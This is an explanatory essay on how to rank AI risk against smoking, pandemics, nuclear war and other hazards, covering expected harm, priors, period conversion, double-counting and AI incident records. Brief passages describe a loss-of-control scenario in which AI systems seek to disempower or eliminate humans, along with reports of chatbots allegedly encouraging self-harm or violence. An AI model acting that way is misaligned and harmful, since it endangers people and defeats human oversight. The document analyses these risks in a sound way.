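# Ranking AI Risk Against Other Large-Scale Hazards: Harm Records, Base Rates and Expert Judgement

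## What is being compared, and the ideas the comparison needs

Comparative risk assessment compares hazards by the harm they do or could do, so that governments and the public can decide which deserve attention first. A hazard is a source of possible large-scale harm, such as smoking, nuclear weapons or new viruses. In recent years these comparisons have come to include artificial intelligence (AI), which is hard to place. Smoking kills millions of people every year and wars kill many thousands, while far fewer deaths have so far been traced to AI. Yet many experts rank AI among the worst threats of the century.

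In October 2026, the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a panel of several dozen experts, named 17 threats. The panel found "extinction potential" in only two of them, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, as Common Dreams reported in *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. The other 15, including smoking, conventional war and air pollution, went into a second class. According to Asianet Newsable's *Global Health Review Flags Seventeen Growing Threats That Could Shape Humanity's Future*, these threats could cause more than a billion disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) by 2100. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. The Lancet's own editorial called the likelihood of both extinction threats low, so the panel's gravest class ranks two unlikely threats above some that already kill people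 in great numbers.

### Harm done, harm expected, worst possible harm

The oddity disappears once it is clear how each list ranks hazards. A list may rank them by the harm they have already done, the worst harm they could do, or their expected harm, which is the average harm across possible futures, weighted by the probability of each.

Suppose a habit kills 8 million people every year, while a device has never hurt anyone but has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing all 8 billion people alive. A ranking by past harm puts the habit first and omits the device. The device comes first if hazards are ranked by worst possible harm, by a factor of a thousand. Their expected harm is equal, because a thousandth of 8 billion is 8 million. The device's expected harm would be a tenth of the habit's if the yearly chance of disaster were one in 10,000, and ten times the habit's if it were one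 in 100. Much of the disagreement over AI is about a probability of this kind, which nobody can work out from a count of past deaths.

People who seem to contradict each other are sometimes answering different questions. In *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?* (Broad and Metz, 2026), Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that a virus escaping from a laboratory and killing millions worried him far more than an AI doing the same. Etzioni held the harm fixed, at millions of deaths, and compared probabilities. The Lancet Commission's top class is based on how bad the worst case could be, so his judgement and the Commission's could both be right.

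### Risk, and the thresholds for disaster

Risk can be measured as expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity. A 1% chance of a flood that would drown 1,000 people is a risk of ten deaths. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) use this definition in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, and they warn that many published figures give a probability but leave the severity vague. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) divided severity into scope, the number of people at risk, and intensity, how badly each would suffer. A recession has wide scope and low intensity, while a fatal car crash has narrow scope and high intensity.

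Words like "low" are a poor substitute for a number for either factor. Broad and Metz report that scientists rate the threat of a pandemic that wipes out most of humanity as low, and give as an example the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in 30 over a hundred years. ÓhÉigeartaigh's research review, *Extinction of the human species*, cites Ord's one in 30 for engineered pathogens as a high estimate. If such a pandemic killed everyone, a one in 30 chance would mean an expected toll of roughly 270 million deaths over the century, or more than two and a half million a year, which the word "low" does not convey.

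Severity needs thresholds too. A catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, which today means over 800 million deaths. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes another definition that starts at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, with estimates running from about 17 million to 100 million people, so it meets the 10 million threshold but not the 10% one. A survey of 272 AI experts, which NDTV Profit described in *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, used a far lower threshold of mass casualties or losses above 100 billion dollars. One very destructive hurricane can do that much damage. The experts put the chance of such harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5%, which is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a tenth of humanity dies.

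Extinction is the death of all humans, though some surveys also count a world with fewer than 5,000 survivors. An asteroid ten kilometres across, like the one that struck 66 million years ago, might cause extinction, though some scholars expect a few populations to survive the impact. Existential catastrophe is a broader term that covers both extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a world tyranny that surveillance makes impossible to overthrow.

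A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could be a catastrophe without being an existential one. One modelling team whose work ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews estimated that the smoke and famine after such a war could kill over 2 billion people, more than twice the threshold for a catastrophe. Another team, modelling how the fires would behave, predicted much less soot and milder effects. Bostrom ruled out a war even of the larger size as an existential risk, because humanity would eventually recover. For AI, one path the Lancet Commission describes is a loss of control in which AI systems seek to disempower or eliminate humans. Disempowerment could be an existential catastrophe with few deaths, so a ranking by deaths would miss it.

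### Base rates, reference classes and priors

Probability can mean a frequency, which is the share of past trials or years in which an event occurred, or a degree of belief, which is how strongly a person expects the event. A person gives reasons for a degree of belief that others can challenge, and revises it as evidence comes in.

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases. Bostrom quotes an estimate that a body at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, which gives a base rate of one in 5,000 per century. Someone who knew nothing else about asteroids could use that figure as a prior, the probability they assign before considering a given body of evidence. The evidence here comes from astronomers, who have now plotted the paths of 95% of the asteroids of that size. If none of those is on course to hit, the risk comes only from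 the remaining 5%, and the probability drops to about a twentieth of the prior, or one in 100,000. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a similar published figure of one in 120,000 for the coming century.

A base rate comes from a set of comparable cases, called its reference class, and choosing those cases requires judgement. If the question is how large a share of a population a new disease could kill, the 1918 influenza suggests a few per cent, but the epidemics that followed European colonists to the Americas killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population. We cannot tell from the death counts which of these is the better comparison for a future engineered virus.

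AI has no equivalent of the search of the sky, so the prior matters far more. Beard and colleagues observe that in most sciences a poor prior does little harm because evidence soon outweighs it, but that evidence about human extinction is too sparse to do this. Suppose one person starts with a 10% probability of disaster and another with one in 10,000, and both then learn of a test result that is twice as likely if the danger is real. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, moves the first person to about 18% and the second to about one in 5,000. Neither has made a mistake, but the first estimate, which was 1,000 times the second, is still about 900 times as high.

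### Three meanings of "track record"

Both sides in the dispute over AI appeal to track records, but they often mean different things by the phrase. A technology's harm record is the documented deaths, illness and damage it has caused so far. For nuclear weapons in war, that record consists of the bombing of two cities in 1945 and nothing since. The Lancet Commission also counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. A close call, or near miss, is an event that could have become a disaster but did not, so it adds nothing to the death count.

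The record of warnings is how often past alarms about technologies proved right or wrong. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. People also predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, which happened despite the prediction. Bostrom, who gives both examples, counts the burning atmosphere as a real risk at the time because nobody could yet rule it out. On that view, a reasonable warning can turn out false, which makes the record harder to score than it looks.

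A forecasting record is the accuracy of a person's or group's past predictions. If a forecaster gave each of a hundred events a 10% chance and about ten happened, the record is good in that respect, regardless of what the technologies in question did or what other people feared.

Keeping these apart helps with an objection that Broad and Metz report. Zack Korman, the founder of an AI security company, argues that too many of those who warn of AI "interpret all events in light of this story" they have told for more than a decade. Branton DeMoss, an AI researcher at Oxford, objects that the debate's framing predates deep learning, the method behind today's systems. The objection concerns how people formed their beliefs, so AI's short harm record neither supports nor refutes it. A forecasting record can only consist of things people said beforehand, so holding a belief early is not itself a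 fault. A string of specific early predictions that failed and that the worriers never revised would count against them.

### From accident statistics to extinction lists

The systematic comparison of technological hazards is usually traced to *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), in which the American engineer Chauncey Starr compared the benefits of technologies with the accidental deaths they caused. Starr reasoned that society had reached acceptable balances between the two by trial, error and correction, so an analyst could infer those balances from historical statistics. Three of his results became famous. The public seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they were voluntary, as in sport, than when they were involuntary. People seemed to use the death rate from disease as a yardstick for the risks they would tolerate. And the acceptable risk seemed to grow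 with roughly the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would lead people to accept about eight times the risk.

Starr's numbers did not hold up when Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reran the analysis on his data. The third-power law rested partly on data from miners, whose accident rates climbed steeply with their wages. Otway and Cohen subtracted two dollars an hour as pay for the work itself, leaving only the part that could be compensation for danger. The steep curve then became almost a straight line. For involuntary risks Starr had four data points, one of them placed arbitrarily. Without that point, the best fit was close to a sixth power. The fitted lines for voluntary and involuntary risks also crossed, which made the factor of 1,000 look speculative. Starr had hedged these figures, but later readers often dropped the hedges. Otway and Cohen also doubted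 the method's broader assumption that attitudes revealed in the past will hold in the future, because technology is changing the society that holds them.

Other researchers asked people directly. The psychologist Paul Slovic (2012), in *The perception gap*, describes surveys in which the public rated nuclear power and nuclear waste as high risks and medical X-rays and natural radon gas as much lower ones. Most radiation experts saw less danger than the public did in nuclear power and waste, and more in X-rays and radon. Slovic argues that people's acceptance of a risk depends on several factors besides its size, including trust. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, applied similar reasoning to AI in an interview with Broad and Metz. He said that people tolerate the risks they are used to and fear new ones, and that AI is new, poorly understood and outside their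 perceived control. These reasons for fearing AI don't establish how dangerous it is. Alarm is a poor measure of danger, and so is calm, since radon is familiar and natural but, in the experts' view, underrated.

Starr and Slovic dealt mostly with hazards that societies had lived with for years. Bostrom's 2002 paper turned to disasters that nobody could learn from by trial and error, and it ranked causes of extinction in rough order of likelihood. It put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, in the form of microscopic self-copying machines, first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living, a badly programmed superintelligence and an engineered pathogen. Natural disease, despite its enormous harm record, came ninth of eleven. Bostrom offered the order as a basis for discussion and called the probabilities subjective, but thought it misguided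 to put the overall chance of an existential disaster below 25%. Such rankings depend heavily on the judgement of whoever makes them, and the Lancet Commission's list of 17 threats omits nanotechnology, which Bostrom put first.

The comparison reached a wide audience on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble saying that the statement was meant to open up discussion of risks that people found hard to voice.

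The sentence ranks priorities for action, which depend on what can be done about a threat as well as on its size. It gives no probability or date, and is more careful than much of what people have since drawn from it. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made a stronger claim, putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The two hazards chosen for comparison also fit poorly with a claim about extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers nuclear war unlikely to kill everyone directly and knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of extinction. Both hazards have long records of harm and could plausibly kill vast numbers of people. AI has a short record, but the signatories think it could have a worse outcome.

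## Deciding what to compare: the measure of harm, the period and the boundaries

The 2023 statement on extinction left open what period it covered and how to count harm short of extinction. Anyone turning such a statement into a ranking has to settle both, and also decide which AI systems count, what safeguards to assume, and which hazard to record a disaster under when it has several causes. Any of these choices can change AI's rank.

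### Measures of harm

Deaths are the obvious unit, since most countries register them and people agree on what a death is. But a death count gives a child killed in an epidemic the same weight as a 90-year-old smoker, and it omits people left blind or disabled. Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which the Lancet Commission used, account for both age at death and disability, and they suit hazards that cause long illness. They miss the loss of liberty, because a healthy person who lives to 85 under a tyranny adds no DALYs to the total. A monetary measure can include wrecked power grids and lost wages, which matters for cyberattacks, but it makes a flooded rich suburb look worse than a famine among people who own little.

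Another option is to rank hazards by their probability of passing a threshold, such as the death of a tenth of humanity. Forecasts of this kind can be checked against what happens, and the measure suits hazards whose main danger lies in their worst cases. Smoking drops out of such a ranking because it kills millions of people every year but never hundreds of millions at once. The measure also makes no distinction between a disaster that kills 900 million people and one that kills everyone.

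Using extinction as the measure removes that last problem but ignores every lesser harm. How much extra weight extinction deserves depends on whether future people count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, distinguishes a person-affecting view, which considers only people now alive, from an impersonal view, which also considers all the generations that might follow. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. On the person-affecting view, the death of all 8 billion people is therefore comparable to about 130 years of ordinary deaths, a total that an everyday hazard could approach in time. On the impersonal view, it could be far worse. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites critics who reply that a focus on hypothetical future lives draws attention away from catastrophes that marginalised and indigenous peoples already suffer. Mortality data cannot settle this dispute, so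 any ranking needs to list extinction separately.

Permanent disempowerment, which Toby Ord called "a world in chains" in an interview with Andy Fitch, needs one too, since neither deaths nor money would capture it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to put such losses on the same scale as deaths and damage in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts behind the 21.5% figure quoted earlier. Their "catastrophic" level starts at 1 million deaths, 100 billion dollars of damage or an intangible harm such as authoritarian lock-in, which equates one death with 100,000 dollars. The researchers warn that lock-in may belong closer to 100 million deaths, and that some experts may have judged whichever harm was easiest to quantify. A percentage on this scale estimates the chance of some very serious harm but doesn't show which harm the experts had in mind.

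### From yearly risks to longer periods

Changing the measure and the period can greatly narrow a dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks on their disagreement. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. For a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population and very low well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%. The measure and the period changed together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The period did matter, because the worried group placed most of its probability before 2100 and the sceptics spread theirs across the millennium.

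For a hazard that poses the same risk every year, converting between periods takes one formula. If the yearly probability of disaster is p, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one disaster is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* supplies two yearly figures to try it on. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. If those rates held every year, the results would be:

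| Yearly probability | 10 years | 75 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 20% | 26% |
| 1.5% | 14% | 68% | 78% |

Multiplying 1.5% by 100 years gives 150%, which cannot be a probability. It is the expected number of epidemics, 1.5, a useful figure for disasters that can strike more than once. The table also shows that gaps between probabilities narrow over longer periods, from fivefold in one year to threefold over a century. Mixing periods distorts comparisons more, because it can make the likelier hazard look much less likely. A hazard listed at 0.3% a year is more than twice as likely to strike over a century as one listed at 10% a century.

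The formula can also be rearranged to give the annual probability, p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). The 21.5% that Saeri and colleagues' experts gave for five years is equivalent to 4.7% a year. At that rate, such harm would be 97% likely over 75 years, but the experts did not forecast this. They were judging the years from 2025 to 2030, and the extrapolation holds only if later years are equally dangerous.

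### Steady hazards and one-time transitions

Much of the argument about AI concerns a transition to far more capable systems, a period that would be more dangerous than the years before or after it. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction between state risks and step risks to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it adds up for as long as the condition lasts. Asteroids and nuclear arsenals both pose state risks. A step risk, which Ord calls a transition risk, comes from moving into a new condition, and its size generally does not depend on how long the move takes.

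A yearly average is misleading here, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose nuclear weapons carry a 0.3% risk of catastrophe every year, while AI carries a 10% risk in total, all of it in the 2030s. Nuclear weapons then rank first over the century, by 26% to 10%, but AI ranks first over the 2030s, by 10% to 3%. Averaged over the century, AI's risk is about 0.1% a year, which is roughly a tenth of the true figure for the 2030s and too high for every other decade. If the passage might not happen in the chosen period, the risk also has to be multiplied by the probability that it does, so a 50% chance of the passage and a 10% chance that it goes wrong if it happens make a 5% risk.

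The distinction also affects what people should do. A state risk is a reason to leave the dangerous condition soon, whereas a transition risk does not in general favour either haste or delay. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judged that the state risks of the world before advanced AI were low compared with the risk of the transition. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of the book, this was a large part of why he thought fast progress in computer hardware was undesirable.

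The two kinds of risk can overlap. The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition that created a lasting danger, and AI could do the same. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the "decisive" catastrophe that most AI warnings describe with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller, connected disruptions gradually push society past critical thresholds. An accumulative catastrophe does not fit the model of a single dangerous transition. Bostrom (2026) models AI's arrival as one launch but concedes that the real process may be continuous.

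An estimate for AI can allow for both by combining a transition risk t with a yearly risk p over the m years that follow:

P = 1 − (1 − t)(1 − p)^m.

If the transition risk t is 10% and the annual risk p is 0.1% for the next 60 years, the total risk is about 15%. People who expect a single dangerous transition will put most of the risk into t, while those who fear that risk will accumulate slowly will put most of it into p and may let p rise over time.

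### Which AI systems, and which safeguards

An estimate for today's AI can draw on incidents and tests. But many people who call AI an extinction threat mean much more capable systems, so a low estimate for current ones does not address their concern. Both kinds of estimate are safer if they specify a capability rather than a date. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic study expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey, so a forecast about future AI now applied to an existing product. The other hazards need the same treatment, since comparing the AI of 2040 with today's biotechnology would bias the result.

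The natural baseline for AI risk is the present level of safeguards, because the records of other hazards already reflect the safeguards against them. Today's nuclear risk is the risk with treaties and hotlines in place, and today's smoking deaths come after decades of health warnings. Comparing these with AI risk without any safeguards would compare controlled hazards with an uncontrolled one, although a no-safeguards estimate is useful for judging how much the safeguards achieve. An estimate with extra safeguards shows what danger would remain after a serious effort.

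The baseline can matter more than the choice between neighbouring hazards. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about a future in which governments and companies add no new AI-specific measures, and the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. With "pragmatic mitigations", only five risks stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%. Safeguards also made a large difference in the epidemic study. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models' weights private and blocked attempts to get round their rules, and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these forecasts the safeguards would undo about nine tenths of the increase, but nobody has yet seen them tested against a determined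 attacker in that situation.

Beard and colleagues also assume people will go on reducing risks about as much as they do now. They suspect this assumption overstates the danger because it leaves out future technical and political remedies, but add that economic development can make global systems more fragile. They also note that an assessment can change the risk it describes, for instance by prompting precautions.

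### Disasters with more than one cause

If someone uses AI to design a pathogen that kills a tenth of humanity, the disaster could be counted under AI, biology or both. Such cases may be a large part of the total. Of the three paths to an AI catastrophe that ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews, one involves war and another involves sciences such as biology. The same problem arises when classifying risks within AI. Saeri and colleagues note that AI help with a bioweapon "plausibly belongs in both" their weapons category and their dangerous-capabilities category.

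Counting such a disaster twice can change the order of a ranking. Suppose that over some period the chance of a catastrophe is 3% from nuclear war, 2% from AI without any pathogen, 1% from pathogens engineered without AI, and 1.5% from pathogens engineered with AI. For simplicity, suppose also that at most one of these happens. An analyst who enters the 1.5% under both AI and biology puts AI first, at 3.5%, and gets a total of 9% instead of 7.5%.

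One repair is to assign each disaster by necessary cause, asking whether it would have happened without AI. Say that 0.9 points of the 1.5 would have happened anyway, through ordinary laboratory skill. Those go to biology and the other 0.6 go to AI. The other repair is to report the overlap on its own line. Both put nuclear war first:

| Hazard | Overlap counted twice | Assigned by necessary cause | Overlap reported separately |
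|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Nuclear war | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Engineered pathogens | 2.5% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Pathogens designed with AI | – | – | 1.5% |
| Total | 9.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

The 3.5% is correct as the probability of a catastrophe in which AI plays any part. But it misleads when listed beside figures that exclude catastrophes with shared causes, or when someone adds up the column.

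Assigning by necessary cause suits a decision about AI because it shows how much risk would disappear without AI. In the epidemic study, if the whole rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is attributed to AI, then AI accounts for four fifths of the risk. But a disaster can have two necessary causes. A pathogen designed with AI also needs biotechnology, so an analyst who asked what would have happened without biotechnology would put the entire 1.5% under biology. Reporting the overlap separately is the better default because it avoids that choice and lets readers regroup the figures.

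War raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Ord told Fitch that people tend to consider existential risks separately and so miss the factors that affect several of them. He estimated that ruling out war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of the coming century's existential risk. The figures for nuclear weapons, pathogens and AI already include that tenth, so a separate entry for war would count it twice.

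### AI as a reducer of other risks

AI could also make other hazards smaller. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom argues that not building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) also carries risks, because people would go on dying of disease and facing war and new weapons. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if it goes well. Building it then raises life expectancy if the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x must be below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would drop to one in three. Both results count only the life-years of people now alive, so someone who gives weight to future generations need not accept them.

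Such benefits belong in a separate entry, because subtracting them from AI's own risk hides how large that risk is. In the invented example above, the nuclear risk was 0.3% a year, or 26% over a century. Suppose the transition to advanced AI comes at the start of the century, carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and, if it succeeds, halves the annual nuclear risk. The chance of getting through the century is then 90% × 86%, or about 77.5%, so the combined risk falls from 26% to 22.5%. Readers given only the net figure would see a modest gain in safety and miss the 10% risk of an AI catastrophe. If that catastrophe meant extinction and the nuclear one left billions alive, the option with the lower total risk could still be worse. The assumed halving also needs as much evidence as any claim about AI's dangers.

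### A specification to reuse

For each hazard, the ranking should estimate the probability of a catastrophe, defined as the death of over 10% of people within five years, both in the next ten years and by 2100. It should also give expected deaths and disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) per year, the probability of extinction, and the probability of permanent disempowerment without mass death. A constant yearly risk p becomes 1 − (1 − p)^n over n years. For a transition, the ranking should state how likely it is to happen in the period, how likely it is to go wrong, and what yearly risk remains afterwards. The main estimates should assume that every technology advances as expected and that safeguards stay at today's level, and they should name the AI capabilities assumed. A second estimate should add named extra measures. Each disaster should count only once, so those that involve both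 AI and another hazard need their own line. The ranking should estimate the other hazards without any help from AI, then list separately how far AI might reduce them and under what conditions.

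## Collecting the harm record of AI and of other hazards

Estimates of expected harm usually start from the harm a hazard has already done, which researchers measure in different ways. Some figures are counts of identified victims. Others come from attribution, in which epidemiologists calculate what share of known deaths a cause such as smoking explains, or from models that infer unrecorded deaths, for instance from radiation doses. AI's record consists almost entirely of counted cases. Most of the large tolls it is compared with come from attribution or models, which capture much more harm, so the comparison tends to understate AI's share.

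### The older hazards

The broadest source is the Global Burden of Disease study, coordinated by researchers at the University of Washington. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025) estimates that disease and injury caused the loss of 2.80 billion disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) in 2023. It attributes 1.27 billion of these to 88 risk factors that people could in principle change. High blood pressure ranked first, at 8.4% of all DALYs, and particulate air pollution ranked just above smoking. Smoking accounted for 5.8%, or about 162 million DALYs, with an uncertainty range of 4.8% to 7.1%. That is about half the burden of all injuries, including road crashes, falls, violence and war, which comes to about 320 million DALYs when the study's totals for all diseases are subtracted from the overall figure.

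Attribution compares the real world with one in which the exposure is absent. If a share p of the population smokes, and smokers die of a disease at R times the rate of non-smokers, the fraction of deaths from that disease that smoking explains is

p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1)).

If a fifth of people smoke and smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 20, smoking accounts for 3.8/4.8, or 79%, of lung cancer cases. Nobody can tell which individual cases those are. The Global Burden of Disease study used a more elaborate calculation of this kind for 676 pairs of risks and outcomes. Smoking and high blood pressure can both contribute to the same heart attack, so the figures for separate risks overlap and cannot simply be added.

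The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes estimates of deaths from tobacco, road crashes and COVID-19. The *State of Global Air* report covers deaths from air pollution, and the Lancet Countdown, an annual review of climate and health, covers deaths from heat. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counts people killed in war and other organised violence.

| Hazard | Deaths | Period | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
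| Air pollution | 7.9 million a year | 2023 | Attributed |
| Tobacco | Over 7 million a year | Recent years | Attributed |
| Road traffic | 1.19 million a year | 2021 | Counted, with models where registration is poor |
| Heat | 546,000 a year | 2012–2021 | Modelled |
| War and organised violence | About 160,000 a year | 2024 | Counted from reports |
| COVID-19 | 14.9 million | 2020–2021 | Modelled |
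| 1918 influenza | 17–100 million | 1918–1920 | Modelled |
| Atomic bombings | 110,000–210,000 | To the end of 1945 | Reconstructed from partial counts |
| Bhopal gas leak | 5,295 (Indian government); over 20,000 (Amnesty International) | From 1984 | Counted; estimated |
| Chernobyl | 30 within months; up to 4,000 eventually | From 1986 | Counted; modelled |

Counts can fall far short of the real toll. Governments reported about 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths for 2020 and 2021. WHO's much larger figure is the number of deaths above the level expected from earlier years, so it includes people who died untested or because they could not get hospital care. The Uppsala researchers count only deaths they can tie directly to violence, which excludes deaths from the famine and disease that follow a war.

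Estimates from models depend on the assumptions behind them. An international panel's figure of 4,000 deaths from Chernobyl covers only the most heavily exposed people. A 2006 report for the Greens in the European Parliament also included small doses received by people elsewhere, and predicted 30,000 to 60,000 deaths. No study could find these extra cancers among the many millions that would occur anyway.

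The table also mixes yearly tolls with single events. Deaths from the 1918 influenza, averaged over the 108 years since, come to between 160,000 and 930,000 a year. Even the highest estimate is below the current number of road deaths each year.

### What the AI databases count

AI has no equivalent of a death registry. Researchers rely mainly on two collections of incidents, both drawn largely from the news. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, indexes "harms or near harms" from AI systems in use, and its numbering had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs the other. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models then pick out the events in which AI caused harm ("incidents") or plausibly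 could have ("hazards"). In early December 2026 the OECD listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards.

Neither total measures the amount of harm, and the tenfold gap between them has much to do with definitions and methods. The OECD's definition of an incident includes breaches of intellectual property rights, so it has entries for both a deadly air strike and a Dutch company's lawsuit over the use of its product data to train ChatGPT.

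Growth in the number of entries is also hard to interpret. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports to the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. For 2025, Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* gives 346 incidents, while Globaia, citing Stanford University's AI Index, gives 362. The database's editors keep adding cases from past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), so such differences are unsurprising.

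The editors' own choices affect the numbers too. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 148 new records for May to July 2026, compared with 108 in Atherton's roundup for the three months to January. The later batch included a cluster from Kosovo because Atherton had searched for older local reports of election deepfakes there. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The OECD notes that incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using a share is an attempt to adjust for the volume of AI coverage, but a surge of business stories about AI would lower it even if harm did not fall.

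Both collections miss harm that never reaches the news, and the OECD acknowledges that its monitor probably holds only some of the cases. Both also miss harm that builds up gradually. A research group at MIT rates the severity of each case in the AI Incident Database, but MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* notes that rating single incidents cannot capture diffuse effects such as job losses.

Severity is a matter of judgement. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the same ten incident reports and rated ten types of harm in each. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample is small, but the result is a reason for caution about any chart of "severe" AI incidents.

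### Deaths and losses linked to AI

The AI-linked deaths that have drawn the most attention involve chatbots. Sixteen-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT that allegedly reinforced his distress. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT contributed to his death, Voice&Data reports. Atherton's batch for May to July 2026 has 11 records of chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or dangerous advice. They include a mass shooting at Florida State University, which ChatGPT allegedly helped the attacker plan, and a killing in Maine by a person in a delusional state. Nearly all the record titles include "reportedly" or "allegedly" because few of these claims have been tested in court.

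Road deaths are better documented because police and federal investigators examine them. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, with a safety driver at the wheel. In 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration linked at least 13 fatal crashes to drivers' misuse of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. The law firm Reyes Law counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, up to August 2026 and describes their cause as unproven. According to the Arizona Daily Star's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, in one of them a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled.

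Harm from military use could outweigh all other harm in the AI record. The AI Incident Database lists an American strike on an Iranian primary school on 28 February 2026 in which an AI targeting system was "reportedly implicated". A news summary in the OECD monitor, apparently about the same strike, mentions a target recognition error and over 160 civilian deaths. If investigators confirmed that account, the strike would pass the 50-death threshold that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* used when asking experts about a major AI-driven harm event. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported in 2024 that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender in Gaza to mark up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army denied using AI to identify militants.

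The death toll also depends on what counts as AI. One of the earliest entries in the AI Incident Database covers the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people after a flight-control program repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Many engineers would call that program ordinary automation. If we define AI strictly and require strong proof, the toll is perhaps a few dozen deaths, mostly on the roads. If we also include the Boeing crashes and AI-assisted targeting, it rises to hundreds or many thousands. Even that would be a small fraction of the world's road deaths in a single year.

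Financial losses are larger but just as hard to attribute to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute cites an FBI figure of nearly 21 billion dollars lost to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about double the 2022 total, but the AI-assisted share is unknown. Individual cases vary widely in size. A Florida couple lost 45,000 dollars to criminals posing as Elon Musk. In Taiwan, prosecutors charged 57 people over a romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software and took at least 28 million dollars from more than 20,000 victims. That sum is about a thousandth of the FBI's yearly figure, so it would take a very long time to reach a credible total by adding up publicised cases.

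### When AI is one cause among several

The necessary-cause test gives a clearer answer in some of these cases than in others. The motorcyclist would probably have died even if a human had been driving the car in front. The Taiwanese group might have deceived many of the same people without the software, since romance scams are older than voice cloning. To apply the test to the school strike, an investigator would need to know what the system recommended, who checked it, and whether older intelligence methods would have picked the same building, and armed forces rarely publish this information.

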